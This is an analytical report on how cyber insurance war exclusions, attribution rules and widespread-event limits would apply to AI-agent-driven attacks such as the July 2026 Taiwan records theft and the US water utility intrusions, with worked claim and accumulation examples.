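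The trade press often describes these exclusions imprecisely. Grimshaw, quoted in Insurance Business' *War exclusions protect insurers as cyber spillover risk emerges*, said that cyber insurance won't cover "anything when it comes to war or state-backed attacks", which is true of LMA 5564A but not of the other three clauses. Lloyd's told its syndicates what an exclusion had to achieve, and they can choose among several wordings. Rosanes incorrectly writes, in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, that Lloyd's made LMA 5567 compulsory for all standalone cyber policies.

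### What counts as war and as a cyber operation

The 2023 clauses define war as "armed conflict involving physical force", between states or in a civil war, rebellion or similar conflict. Hacking alone therefore does not count as war under them, which removes the main argument in Merck's case.

The exclusions apply to any state cyber operation that is part of a war or of the "immediate preparation" for one, however little harm it does. China and Taiwan were not in armed conflict in July 2026. If China had invaded the following week, an insurer could have argued that the theft of the justice ministry's records was preparation for the invasion. Without an invasion, that argument fails, and even a war some years later would probably not make the July attack "immediate" preparation.

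A cyber operation is the use of a computer by a state, or by somebody under its direction or control, to disrupt systems or to copy, remove, alter or destroy information. Using AI agents in this way fits the definition with little difficulty, because agents are software that somebody uses and the definition does not require a person to choose each step.

The word "copy" is new, and it matters for record theft. The original 2021 version of LMA 5567, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, covered only operations to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". Hackers who copy a file and leave the original alone arguably do none of these things, so a company with the 2021 wording could argue that a pure theft of data was not a cyber operation, whoever carried it out.

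The words "direction" and "control" resemble the wording of the international-law rule on private groups that work for a state. But the clauses do not refer to international law, and a court might give the words their ordinary meaning. That would make it easier for an insurer to show that a state controlled a contractor that regularly works for its intelligence ministry. The policyholder would still have a good argument against the exclusion if the contractor stole data on its own initiative and later sold it to the ministry.

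The exclusions are also harder to apply when an agent picks its own targets. If a state tells a contractor to attack Taiwan's government, and the contractor's agents move on to an American energy company without further instructions, the policyholder could argue that no state directed an attack on the company. The insurer could reply that the state directed the use of the agents and accepted that they would choose targets. Both readings are plausible, which should help the policyholder, since the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies.

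### Whether record theft can harm a state enough

Three of the four clauses exclude a peacetime operation only if it makes some country an "impacted state". Under LMA 5567A this means that the operation "has had a major detrimental impact" on either of two things:

- the state's functioning, because of disruption to the availability, integrity or delivery of an essential service
- the state's security or defence.

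Theft of records rarely meets the test for essential services. The clause lists utilities, health services and financial institutions as examples, but copying a utility's personnel files does not interrupt anyone's electricity. No published account of the July attack reports that a public service stopped. If an energy company cut off its customers while it dealt with an intrusion, the insurer would have a stronger case for applying the exclusion, but would still have to show major harm to the country.

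The test for security or defence is more dangerous for policyholders because it does not require any disruption. The theft of a list of undercover officers, for example, could seriously damage a country's security without interrupting any services. Some of the Taiwanese records might identify people in sensitive work, but no one has published evidence that they do. The words "has had" also mean that the harm must already have happened, so a risk of future misuse is probably not enough. On the known facts, the July theft falls well short of the threshold, even with proof that China ordered it.

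It is unclear how much harm a more serious attack would have to cause for the exclusion to apply. In *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), the law firm Allens asks whether a major impact requires harm to human life or only disruption to daily life. It warns that an insurer could invoke the exclusion after a large attack on a single business that provides an essential service. Simmons & Simmons ask how long the impairment must last and whether the exclusion still applies if the state restores its security quickly, and they call these questions untested.

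Allens' worry about a single business seems justified. The Lloyd's Market Association's notes on assessed wordings, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), describe a variant of LMA 5567B that does not exclude an operation affecting only the policyholder. This would be unnecessary if the standard clause clearly had the same effect. A large electricity company would do well to ask for the variant.

A company's claim may also depend on what happened to others, because the threshold applies to the whole operation rather than to each loss. If one operation hit a hundred utilities and the combined outages crippled the country, a company that lost only some files could be denied cover too. The clauses do not specify when many intrusions count as one operation, and this is harder to decide when one system runs eight agents against different targets.

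### Whether Taiwan is a "state"

The LMA texts all define "state" as "sovereign state" but do not define that term further. Most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan, so a policyholder or an insurer might dispute whether it qualifies.

Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state matters mainly for the harm threshold. If it is not, an attack that disabled its power grid could not make it an "impacted state", and companies there would keep their cover under LMA 5566A and 5567A. A Taiwanese policyholder could therefore be better off arguing that Taiwan is not a state. This argument would help even more under the original LMA 5567, because it defines a cyber operation as one against a computer "of or in another state". Beazley's *War and Cyber War Exclusion* (2025) similarly requires harm to the functioning of "another sovereign state".

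Whether Taiwan is a state makes no difference under LMA 5564A, because only the attacker has to be one. It would also make little difference in an armed conflict, because the definition of war includes civil war as well as war between states.

In deciding whether Taiwan counts as a state under an exclusion, a court would probably look at what the parties to the contract meant rather than at diplomatic recognition. Taiwan has its own government, army and courts, and insurers who wrote a clause about attacks on a country's essential services presumably had places like it in mind. An insurer that wants certainty can name Taiwan in the policy. For an American company whose computers are in the United States, the issue would arise only if an attack on Taiwan spread to them.

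### Who decides that a state was behind the attack

Under the original LMA 5567, attribution depends mainly, but not solely, on whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located, including its intelligence and security services, blames another state. While the government is deciding, the insurer may rely on its own "objectively reasonable" inference, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government takes unreasonably long, makes no finding or announces that it cannot make one, the insurer must prove attribution with other evidence.

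The pause is harsh on policyholders because a company has to pay investigators and lawyers in the first days after a break-in. The clause also sets no deadline, so an insurer and its customer could easily argue for months over what counts as an unreasonable time.

The 2023 A versions dropped the procedure and the pause. Insurer and policyholder now "consider such objectively reasonable evidence that is available to them", which may include an official attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer is. The insurer still bears the burden of proof. This is fairer, but it gives no guidance on what happens if the two sides disagree about the evidence. LMA 5567B omits attribution altogether. According to the LMA's notes, a firm that wants to use a variant of that clause must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to deal with attribution.

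Some other insurers use a stricter test, under which exclusions apply only after a recognised authority, such as the FBI or a G7 country's intelligence agency, has formally attributed the attack to a state, according to Ryan Specialty, an American broker. The broker thinks this gives policyholders the most predictability. It also gives them a better chance of payment, because a government may know who was responsible and not say so publicly.

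If the policy does not name an authority to decide who was responsible, a government's accusation is only evidence. Peter Halprin, who represents policyholders at Pasich LLP, expects lawsuits in which each side investigates the attack and calls its own experts, whether or not a government has made a finding. In an ordinary civil case, the insurer would need to show that a state was more likely than not behind the attack, without access to secret intelligence and often without the attackers' own files.

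AI agents probably make it harder for insurers to prove that a war exclusion applies, because they can hide where an attack came from. Reed Smith treats hidden origins as a problem for policyholders, and they can be one when a policy limits cover by territory. Under a war exclusion, though, they mostly help policyholders, because the insurer has to identify the state behind the attack.

### How American wordings compare

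American insurers outside Lloyd's do not have to follow its rules. Simmons & Simmons find that many exclusions outside Lloyd's are still identical or close to the 1938 clause. Insurance Business' *Middle East conflict’s cyber spillover tests limits of war wording and sanctions* reports that most major insurers now have some form of cyber war exclusion. Both can be true if "some form" includes older wordings. *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*, from the broker Lockton, reports that some reinsurers, which insure the insurers, now require suitable exclusions, so the Lloyd's approach may spread even where no rule requires it.

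A sample cyber policy from Chubb (2020), one of the largest commercial insurers in the United States, uses older language. It excludes loss from "war or act of war, including undeclared or civil war" and from "warlike action by a military force". It sets no threshold of harm to a state and no test for attribution. An insurer would struggle to apply these exclusions to the theft of personnel records, especially by a contractor for a civilian intelligence service, which is not a military force. After Merck's case, a New Jersey court would be even less likely to call such a theft warlike.

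For a theft like Taiwan's, Chubb's older wording looks better for the customer than LMA 5564A, but its effect is less predictable for a destructive attack. If a Chinese army unit shut down an American power station, the insurer and the customer would again argue about what "warlike" means.

The wording can also vary within one company. The LMA assessed Chubb's larger US policy, Cyber ERM, assuming that the insurer attaches a particular endorsement, so a customer who reads only the main form may miss the exclusion that applies. A US endorsement from NAS Insurance closely follows LMA 5567A. It excludes an operation that makes a sovereign state an "Impacted State", but does not exclude the operation's effects on computers elsewhere.

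### A $12 million claim

Suppose a US energy company has a cyber policy with a $20 million limit and a $1 million retention, the part of a loss it pays itself. AI agents like those in the Taiwan attack compromise its accounts and copy its personnel records but do not interrupt the power supply. The investigation, repairs, notices to employees and legal claims cost $12 million. If the policy covers all of this, the insurer pays $11 million.

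If nobody has attributed the attack to a state, and the only clue is that the files are in simplified Chinese, the insurer can't prove that the exclusion applies, so it owes $11 million under all four model clauses.

Now suppose the US government formally accuses China. The insurer would still owe $11 million under LMA 5567A, because the theft did no major harm to the United States, but the company could receive nothing under LMA 5564A. The company could still question exactly what the government had found, because a statement that the hackers were "linked to" China, or sold data to its agencies, would not show that China directed or controlled them. If the government published evidence as detailed as its evidence on QTFY, and described an order to attack the company, the insurer would probably win.

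LMA 5565B gives a result in between. If the insurer had set a $5 million limit for state operations below the threshold, and the retention were subtracted from the loss first, the insurer would pay $5 million and the company would bear $7 million.

In the third case, the insurer infers that China was involved and no government takes a position. Under LMA 5564A, the insurer still has to prove China's involvement. Simmons & Simmons expect that such an insurer may pay for the first response to the breach while reserving its right to refuse the claim later. The company might then wait a long time for the rest of the money and settle for less than $11 million.

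| Clause | No attribution | US government accuses China | Insurer's own inference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564A | $11 million | Nothing, if the evidence shows direction or control | $11 million, unless the insurer proves its case |
| LMA 5565B, with a $5 million lower limit | $11 million | $5 million, if the evidence shows direction or control | $11 million, or $5 million if the insurer proves its case |
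| LMA 5566A or 5567A | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Original LMA 5567 | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million, possibly after a pause |

The pause on payment in the original LMA 5567 should not apply to this claim, because attribution does not matter if the harm is too small to trigger the exclusion. An insurer could still cite the literal wording, "no loss shall be paid".

Large companies often buy cover in layers from several insurers, whose war exclusions may differ. Rosanes reports that the broker Marsh has seen clients with five or more different war exclusions across one programme. Suppose one insurer covers the energy company's first $10 million above the retention and another covers the next $10 million. If the lower policy contains LMA 5567A and the upper one LMA 5564A, an accusation against China puts only the upper insurer's $1 million at risk. If the clauses are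 swapped, it puts the lower insurer's $10 million at risk, and the company might not collect the last $1 million either if the upper insurer pays only after the lower one has.

### The attacks on US water utilities

In late July 2026 hackers attacked the industrial controls of American water utilities. Snape (2026), in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance’s war exclusion debate*, reported attacks in at least seven states, including on more than 30 community systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. The law firm McCarter & English later put the number of states at 12 or more, and reported that some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Several switched to manual operation, and officials said drinking water stayed safe.

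The unnamed lawyer whom Sellers cites on these attacks warned that "mixed signals" could delay attribution, and the American government has sent such signals. Several US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely attacker but had not reached a definitive conclusion. *Trump Blames Minnesota Cyberattack on Governor, Not Iran* (Mason and Dlouhy, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota officials with whom he has feuded. "I would blame it on Minnesota and the governor," he said, as quoted in Schneier's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026).

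Under the original LMA 5567, an insurer could cite the intelligence agencies and a utility could cite the president, since both are part of the government. The 2023 wording refers to "formal or official attribution", and neither an anonymous briefing nor a president's passing remark clearly qualifies. A summary by the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) gives the phrase as "formal or informal official attribution", which would make the briefing more useful to an insurer, but the published clause does not include "informal".

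The harm threshold would probably preserve the utilities' coverage. "State" means a sovereign state, so the test is whether the attacks did major harm to the United States, not to Minnesota. Disruption to a few dozen local systems that kept supplying water, mostly under manual operation, is unlikely to meet that test.

But unlike the energy company in the example, the utilities could be denied cover even if the attacks did no major harm, because the exclusion also applies to any state cyber operation that is part of a war. Rosanes omits this when writing that LMA 5567 excludes an operation "only" if it has a major detrimental impact. The United States and Iran had been in armed conflict since 28 February, and Steph Barnes, an analyst at the cyber insurer Resilience, told Snape that the attacks were probably retaliation for the conflict. If Iran ordered them, an insurer would have a strong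 argument that they were part of the war.

Barnes also suggested that the political climate may have inspired more groups to attack. This would help the utilities, because a group that sympathises with Iran is not necessarily under its direction or control. Sellers calls the matter a dispute, but neither Sellers nor Rosanes names a utility whose insurer had refused to pay. On 19 August, Rosanes was still writing about how coverage disputes "would" turn out.

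### The Iranian indictment and a new kind of cover

On 18 August a US court unsealed an indictment of 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company that prosecutors accuse of hacking 144 American universities, at least 42 companies and five government agencies. Prosecutors say many of the intrusions were carried out for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that the private victims spent more than $20 million on investigation and repair. The campaign ran until at least December 2017, long before the current conflict.

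Rosanes concludes that cyber policies would probably respond to similar attacks, which is right for policies with LMA 5567. Rosanes also thinks the confirmed link to the Revolutionary Guards supports the case for cover, but it is hard to see how, because a policyholder doesn't have to prove that a state was responsible and such proof can only help the insurer. These victims would keep their cover because the harm to the United States was limited. Under LMA 5564A, the indictment would be the insurer's best evidence, although prosecutors would still have to prove its accusations in court.

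Insurers have also begun to sell the cover that these exclusions remove. *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) describes a policy for American power, water and gas companies that expressly covers attacks by hostile states and the groups they back. Antares, a Lloyd's insurer, supports the policy and developed its wording with another insurer, Canopius. Lloyd's approved the wording, which caps total cover for each client and for all clients together.

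The aim is to stop disputes over attribution from deciding whether a company gets paid. That should work if one insurer provides both this cover and the ordinary cyber policy, because it would owe the money either way, up to the cap. If the policies come from two insurers, the ordinary cyber insurer might refuse to pay because a state was responsible, while the war insurer might refuse because nobody had proved it. The energy company in the example could avoid this by asking both insurers, before it buys, to accept the same test for attribution.

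## Losses that hit many policyholders at once

A large cyber insurer can pay one $12 million claim without much difficulty, but a hundred such claims in the same week would be harder to pay, even if every policy is clear and no war exclusion applies. Insurers call the build-up of losses from a single event "accumulation". The July attack hit one government, so it was not an example, but AI agents that an operator can cheaply reuse against new targets might cause accumulation. Some insurers already pay less, or nothing, for an attack that hits many of their customers at once.

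### The arithmetic of a shared event

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 cyber policies and each attack costs it $2 million. If each policyholder has a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year, and the attacks are independent of each other, the insurer should expect ten attacks and $20 million of losses a year. The total varies little. In about 96 per cent of years the insurer will face between 4 and 16 attacks, costing $8 million to $32 million, and losses should exceed $40 million less than once in 600 years.

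Now suppose the attacks come from one shared event that has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and hits 100 policyholders when it does. Each policyholder still has a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year, and the expected loss is still $20 million a year. But on average, the insurer pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $200 million in the other one.

Suppose the insurer collects $30 million a year in premiums. If the attacks are independent, even a year with 16 attacks costs it only $2 million more than it collected. In the year of the shared event it would be $170 million short, so it has to hold that much extra capital or buy reinsurance. If investors want an 8 per cent annual return on that capital, it costs the insurer $13.6 million a year, or $13,600 per policy, even though expected losses are the same as with independent attacks.

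The insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for shared events. With a cap of $500,000 per policy, the event costs it $50 million instead of $200 million, and its expected loss falls to $5 million a year. The 100 policyholders who are hit bear the other $150 million, or $1.5 million each. Each policyholder has a 1 per cent chance of being hit in a given year, so the cap saves the insurer an average of $15,000 a year per policy. A customer should want at least that much off the premium, and even with that discount, a small company that could not survive a $1.5 million loss would be better off without the cap.

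Reinsurance may help less than the insurer hopes. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events*, an article from about 2023, says that most cyber reinsurance was "quota share", in which the insurer passes on a fixed share of its premiums and losses, and that most contracts capped the reinsurer's losses. If the insurer in the example passed on half of its premiums and losses and the reinsurer's cap was $60 million, the insurer would recover $60 million of its $200 million loss from the shared event, instead of $100 million, and would have to pay the remaining $140 million itself. Chubb would prefer reinsurers to cover losses above a set amount from any one event, as they do for catastrophes in property insurance.

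### How AI agents could link separate losses

*AI Catastrophe Risk*, by the CyberCube analysts Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, lists four components of an accumulation event: an attacker, a method, a technology that many organisations depend on, and the resulting harm. It is unclear whether the July attack involved such a shared technology. Taiwan's ministry mentioned a break-in at a cloud service without saying who else used it, and the other flaws it described were in individual websites.

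Cheap agents could cause losses at many companies at once, even if the companies share no technology. One operator could run copies of the same system against hundreds of companies in a week, exploiting whatever flaw each one had. Human teams rarely had enough skilled people to do this, which is partly why insurers could treat most targeted attacks as independent. Guy Simkin, who runs a company that trains insurance staff, similarly writes in Global Reinsurance that the industry assumed cyber risk was "ultimately human in scale". Simkin expects policies to face dozens or hundreds of AI-driven intrusion attempts within a single coverage period.

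However, an attempted attack does not always lead to an insurance claim. The individual whom Unit 42 described in July targeted more than 460 systems but breached only 14. To breach a hundred targets in a week, an attacker would need a system that works against many kinds of target with little adjustment, and Dream's own account suggests that this adjustment still takes skilled work.

More attacks also don't necessarily mean more accumulation. Tom Dryden of the broker McGill and Partners told Garlick that AI would probably turn "very ordinary hackers" into credible ones. If thousands of them act separately, the yearly chance of an attack in the example might rise from 1 to 2 per cent. Expected losses would double to $40 million, but they would still be fairly predictable, and the insurer could raise its prices to cover them. Raising prices would help much less with a single event that costs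 ten years' expected losses.

Attackers who aren't coordinating can still cause a shared event if they exploit the same flaw at the same time. When the maker of a popular product discloses a flaw, every attacker with a capable agent can start looking for companies that have not fixed it. Garlick reports that this was the initial fear about Anthropic's Mythos model, since finding flaws faster could raise both the number and size of claims across many policyholders.

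### Chubb's wording for widespread events

Chubb introduced separate terms for such events in 2021. It defines a systemic event as a cyber incident that "impacts multiple entities in a single act", and describes its endorsement as addressing events that affect "parties with no relationship to the insured". Every incident is either a "Limited Impact Event", to which the ordinary limits apply, or a "Widespread Event", which can have its own limit, retention and coinsurance (the percentage of a loss that the policyholder keeps). A summary by Chubb (2021) divides widespread events into four kinds:

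- attacks through trusted software from a supplier, such as NotPetya
- attacks on severe flaws that criminals know about before anyone else does
- attacks on severe known flaws that victims have not patched
- all other widespread events, including the failure of a large cloud provider.

Westchester, Chubb's American arm for specialist commercial risks, gives more detail in *Cyber Systemic Risk/Product Update* (2021), a set of answers for brokers. The distinction depends on several defined terms, including "Widespread Trigger" and "Limited Impact Group". Cover for widespread events is optional, and Westchester estimated that ordinary cover would have been enough for about 90 per cent of historical losses. That estimate comes from years when people carried out nearly all attacks by hand or with simple malware, so it may be too high for attacks by AI agents.

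In Westchester's example, a policy has a total limit of $10 million and a limit for widespread events of 5 per cent of that, or $500,000, the same as the cap in the arithmetic above. With 50 per cent coinsurance, a $1 million loss uses up the whole $500,000, while a $500,000 loss costs the insurer $250,000 and leaves $250,000 for later events. The coinsurance doesn't change the payout on a $2 million loss, because half the loss is already above the limit. It reduces the payout only on losses below $1 million. A company that lost $600,000 would collect $500,000 under the limit alone but only $300,000 with the coinsurance.

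In Britain, the schedule to Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022) has a separate line for each of the four kinds, where the insurer fills in the limit, excess and coinsurance. These limits are part of the policy's total limit, and Chubb does not restore them once the policyholder has used them up. The form's general definitions do not include "widespread event", so a British customer should check whether another part of the policy defines it. If none does, the rule on unclear wording could count against Chubb.

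An attack by AI agents on many companies would fit fairly well under "all other widespread events", because Chubb's summary mentions attacks that hackers can carry out "concurrently or automatically" against many victims. The phrase "single act" makes this less certain. If one operator starts a system and the agents break into 100 companies through 100 different flaws, Chubb could call the launch a single act. A policyholder could reply that each break-in was a separate act, since the agents chose a different route into each company. In the worked example, $150 million would depend on which reading applied. The definitions in the endorsement would decide a real claim, but Chubb wrote them before anyone had reported an attack run mostly by agents.

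Under Chubb's loss rules, incident response costs do not count towards the lower limit until it is clear that the event is widespread, and Chubb does not reclaim what it paid before then. This helps a company in the first days of an attack, when nobody knows how many others are affected. It also gives Chubb a reason to classify an event as widespread early, and the policyholder a reason to resist that classification.

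The British form gives no cover for losses from the failure of infrastructure that somebody else runs, including electricity, water, telecommunications, internet services and payment systems. If agents had shut down a Taiwanese power company instead of scanning it, businesses with this policy could not have claimed for trade they lost because of the power cut. The power company itself might still have had a claim, since the infrastructure was its own.

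Chubb says its wording gives customers certainty. It claims in its article that cover does not depend on whether an attacker was state-backed, but the British form's war exclusion partly does. Chubb's argument is stronger on the limits for widespread events, because a customer can see the price of this cover separately and choose how much to buy, as property owners do with earthquake cover. A large company might buy only the cover for widespread events and pay for smaller incidents itself. The choice is less useful to a small company, which may not be able to judge how likely a widespread event is.

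### Rogers's prediction and a stricter exclusion

According to Sellers, Caspar Rogers of Assured expects insurers across the market to revisit wording like Chubb's "Widespread Vulnerability Exclusion". The name is misleading, since Westchester told brokers that it was setting separate terms for widespread events, not excluding them. However, a customer who declines to buy the cover for those events is in the same position as one with an exclusion.

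At least one insurer had gone further before Rogers made the prediction. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026), dated March, is an endorsement that removes almost all cover for a hacking attack if related attacks hit 150 of the company's other policyholders. The insurer counts attacks that the victims discovered, or should have discovered, within 90 days of the first one. Attacks are related if they share any one of these:

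- the same attacker or a coordinated group
- the same method or combination of methods
- the same vulnerability
- the same affected supplier.

This test is easier to apply to AI agents than Chubb's "single act". Attacks by one operator on 151 policyholders would meet it, whatever flaws the agents use. Because agents work fast, enough victims are also more likely to fall within the 90 days. The test based on method could cover far more, because if "method" includes running OpenClaw to look for flaws in websites, attacks by unrelated criminals in different countries might count as one event. A policyholder would want a narrower reading that requires the attackers to use the same technique to get in, and the rule on unclear wording would support that reading.

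The endorsement makes an exception for attacks that trick a policyholder into doing something, so AI-written phishing emails to thousands of companies would not trigger it. It also keeps cover for identity-theft expenses. But a company cannot know, when it buys the policy or even when it makes a claim, how many of the insurer's other customers will report the same kind of attack, while the insurer will know this from its own claims.

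The exclusion also has a sharp cutoff. The next table shows how it applies to the earlier example, assuming each policyholder loses $2 million and has no identity-theft expenses.

| Terms for a shared event | Insurer pays if 100 policyholders are hit | Insurer pays if 151 are hit |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $200 million | $302 million |
| Cap of $500,000 per policy | $50 million | $75.5 million |
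| Houston Casualty Company's exclusion | $200 million | Nothing |

Under the exclusion, the insurer pays in full for a fairly large event and nothing for a slightly larger one. A cap spreads the loss more evenly and still protects the insurer, so it seems better for both sides unless the insurer is too small to afford even the capped amount. The exclusion is a specimen form, which does not show how many policies contain it, and its date rules out any connection with the July attack.

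Other changes in 2026 are weaker evidence for Rogers's prediction. In April, Assured (2026) discussed a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley were introducing lower limits for some AI-related losses, such as fines for misusing AI and the unauthorised use of a company's AI systems. These limits apply even if only one customer is affected, so they address the cost of individual losses rather than accumulation. The exclusions that Jenny Soubra of Verisk described in August would address accumulation, but insurers were still discussing them. George Grimshaw of Clear Group told Garlick that Lloyd's might eventually treat AI attacks as a systemic risk and require an exclusion across its market, as it did for state-backed attacks.

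### A growing market with falling prices

The reinsurer Munich Re estimated that the global cyber-insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 and would reach about $28 billion by 2030, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). This implies growth of about 13 per cent a year. Munich Re sells cover to cyber insurers, so it has an interest in the market's growth.

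Hinton (2026) reported on 1 September 2026, in *Marsh And Resilience Bundle Threat Hunting Into Asia Cyber Insurance*, that global cyber-insurance rates had fallen for three years in a row and that supply still exceeded demand in mature markets. Total premiums can still grow while prices fall if enough new companies buy cover or existing customers buy more. In June 2021, by contrast, the rating agency AM Best called the prospects for cyber insurance "grim", as Westchester told its brokers.

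Falling prices fit Christopher Keegan's view that the market is competitive and profitable and has not yet repriced for attacks like the one on Taiwan. But profits are weak evidence that insurers are charging enough. In the example, an insurer exposed only to the shared event has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without it, and would look extremely profitable the whole time. If competition made that insurer cut its prices by 10 per cent a year for three years, its premiums would fall from $30 million to about $22 million, which barely exceeds its expected losses and leaves very little to pay for the capital it needs.

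Insurers have some good reasons to delay repricing. There have been few claims for AI-driven losses, so underwriters have little data for calculating a new price. Sam Cheshire of the broker Gallagher told Garlick that defenders use AI too. An insurer that raises its prices alone may also lose customers to competitors. Grimshaw expected the current conditions to last unless losses mounted. But if insurers wait to reprice until one event hits many policyholders, the premiums they have collected will be far too small to cover the claims.

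### CyberCube's findings and the questions underwriters ask

In a CyberCube threat briefing on AI in the first half of 2026, William Altman found that AI is making attacks faster, larger and better coordinated, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Rise of AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* (2026). Attackers exploit unpatched systems and badly configured accounts more quickly, and can sometimes do harm before the victim can contain the attack. Altman also warned that many policyholders now depend on the same few cloud companies and AI model developers, which makes them more likely to suffer losses at the same time.

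Neither Asia Insurance Post nor Snape, in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, gives a sample of attacks or explains how CyberCube measured their speed. Laux and colleagues, in a later report based on what they call internal research and analysis, write that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw fell "from months to hours", but they give no data. Taiwan's ministry described a fall from days or weeks to minutes, so the two sources were evidently measuring different things. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits if insurers think their old ones are out of date. The direction of its findings is plausible and agrees with what Dream and Anthropic saw, but an underwriter could not use them to calculate a premium.

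CyberCube takes a fairly measured view. Snape reports that cyber specialists consider widespread catastrophic losses directly linked to AI unlikely in the near term, partly because most companies do not yet rely on AI agents. This limited reliance is a reason to worry less about the failure of a shared AI model, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can use agents against companies that have none.

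The same difference affects the questions that insurers ask before they sell a policy. CyberCube suggests asking what a company's AI agents have permission to do, what safeguards stop them from taking harmful actions, and whether anyone monitors them. A company could have perfect answers to all three and still have the kind of website flaws that hackers exploited in Taiwan. CyberCube also advises insurers to check how quickly a company installs security updates and how well it protects its accounts, which is more relevant to an outside attack. Another of its recommended questions is how quickly a company can recover. Recovery time matters for most claims because lost business is commonly the largest part, but restoring a backup cannot undo the theft of personnel records.

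Answers to an insurer's questionnaire also go out of date. Laux and colleagues note that companies change their use of AI so quickly that even honest answers are likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what for. Simkin argues that a yearly assessment makes little sense when an attacker can find and exploit a flaw in minutes. Continuous checks could especially help with losses that hit many policyholders at once, because an insurer that scans all its customers may find a hundred with the same flaw before an attacker does.

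### Cyber insurance in Asia and Taiwan

The broker Marsh and the cyber insurer Resilience began offering such checks in Asia on 1 September, less than three weeks after the July attack became public. Companies that buy cyber cover through Marsh get continuous scanning of their internet-facing systems at no extra cost. Resilience's analysts filter out about 95 per cent of known flaws as low-risk each year and tell the customer about the rest. Hinton points to Marsh's research from March and slow growth elsewhere as reasons for the launch, and does not connect it with the attack on Taiwan. The service is available throughout Asia except China, so Taiwanese companies can presumably buy it.

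The service might have found some of the flaws that hackers used in July, since those were in public websites. Resilience reports that its customers have fixed 77 per cent of the flaws it warned them about. If the insurer in the example had warned all 100 vulnerable policyholders and 77 had fixed the flaw in time, the shared event would have cost $46 million instead of $200 million. But Resilience's existing customers are mostly medium and large companies in mature markets, and many Asian companies have no security team to act on a warning. Outside scans also miss stolen passwords and hackers who are already inside. Agents that can try every weakness may also exploit some of the flaws that the analysts filtered out.

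For now, low take-up limits what a shared event in Asia could cost insurers. Hinton reports that fewer than 5 per cent of small businesses in many Asian markets have standalone cyber cover. At that rate, an attack on 2,000 small businesses would produce fewer than 100 claims, and the other victims would bear their own losses. Large companies are often underinsured too. In Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, those with revenues in the billions often have limits below $10 million. If the energy company with the $12 million loss had a $5 million limit, it would have to pay at least $7 million itself, even if its insurer accepted the whole claim.

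Hinton gives no separate figures for Taiwan. If take-up there is similar, insurers would have paid little even if the July agents had broken into the energy companies and suppliers they scanned. Insurers that want to grow in Asia because prices are falling elsewhere will take on more of this risk, and they would benefit from agreeing on terms for events that hit many policyholders at once before they sell many policies there.

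## Whether governments should share the largest losses

If one event costs cyber insurers many years of premiums, someone else may have to pay part of the losses. The United States has a backstop for terrorism losses that can cover some cyberattacks, but it would probably pay nothing for an attack like the one on Taiwan. Proposals for a separate cyber backstop have made little progress, and their supporters disagree about which losses it should cover.

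### Conning's argument

The argument Sellers attributes to Conning analysts comes from Jay Sarzen, a Conning director who wrote its March 2026 study of cyber insurance. In Snape's *Why cyber war risks push insurance market toward public-private solution*, Sarzen says that attacks by state-sponsored groups are on a scale "the private market simply cannot absorb". Sarzen gives the hypothetical example of a coordinated attack on power grids, transport or water systems that causes a $5 trillion loss. Conning puts the insurance industry's total reserves at about $1.5 trillion.

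This comparison is weaker than it looks because Sarzen offers no model for the $5 trillion, and insurers would owe only the part that their policies cover. Sarzen concedes that policies already exclude most of the largest potential losses. All the cyber policies that insurers reported to the U.S. Treasury have combined limits of $1.9 trillion, according to its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Those policies therefore could not cost insurers $5 trillion, although a long power cut would also lead to claims on property policies.

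Treasury's own modelling gives much smaller losses. Treasury simulated a ransomware worm spreading through a common operating system and hitting the customers of 61 insurers. The insurers lost $3.29 billion in a 1-in-100-year event and $49.21 billion in a 1-in-1,000-year event. The larger loss is about 3 per cent of the reserves that Conning cites, but nearly 12 times the 61 insurers' annual cyber premiums. The industry could probably survive such a loss, but an insurer that sells little besides cyber cover might not. Treasury left exclusions and reinsurance out of the model, so the insurers' real losses would probably be lower.

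Conning (2026) did not mention a backstop when it announced the study *The Increasing Insurability of Cyber Risk*. Sarzen believes insurers have become much better at covering ordinary losses but still cannot cover the most extreme ones.

Sellers appears to be the only writer who has brought the Taiwan attack into this debate. Conning published its study in March and Treasury its report in June, both before the attack. The attack is also a poor example of Sarzen's problem, because the theft of personnel records from one government is far too small a loss to threaten the insurance industry.

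### How the US terrorism programme works

Before September 2001, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and they then began to exclude it. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in certain types of commercial insurance. Customers can decline it. In return, the government promises to pay part of the losses, in these steps:

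1. The Treasury secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security.
2. The industry's insured losses from certified acts must reach $200 million in a calendar year.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance.
4. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above the deductible.
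5. Neither insurers nor the government pay for losses above a combined cap of $100 billion a year.

Suppose an insurer had $1 billion of relevant premiums last year and has $500 million of certified losses. Its deductible is $200 million. The government pays 80 per cent of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million, and the insurer bears $260 million of the loss.

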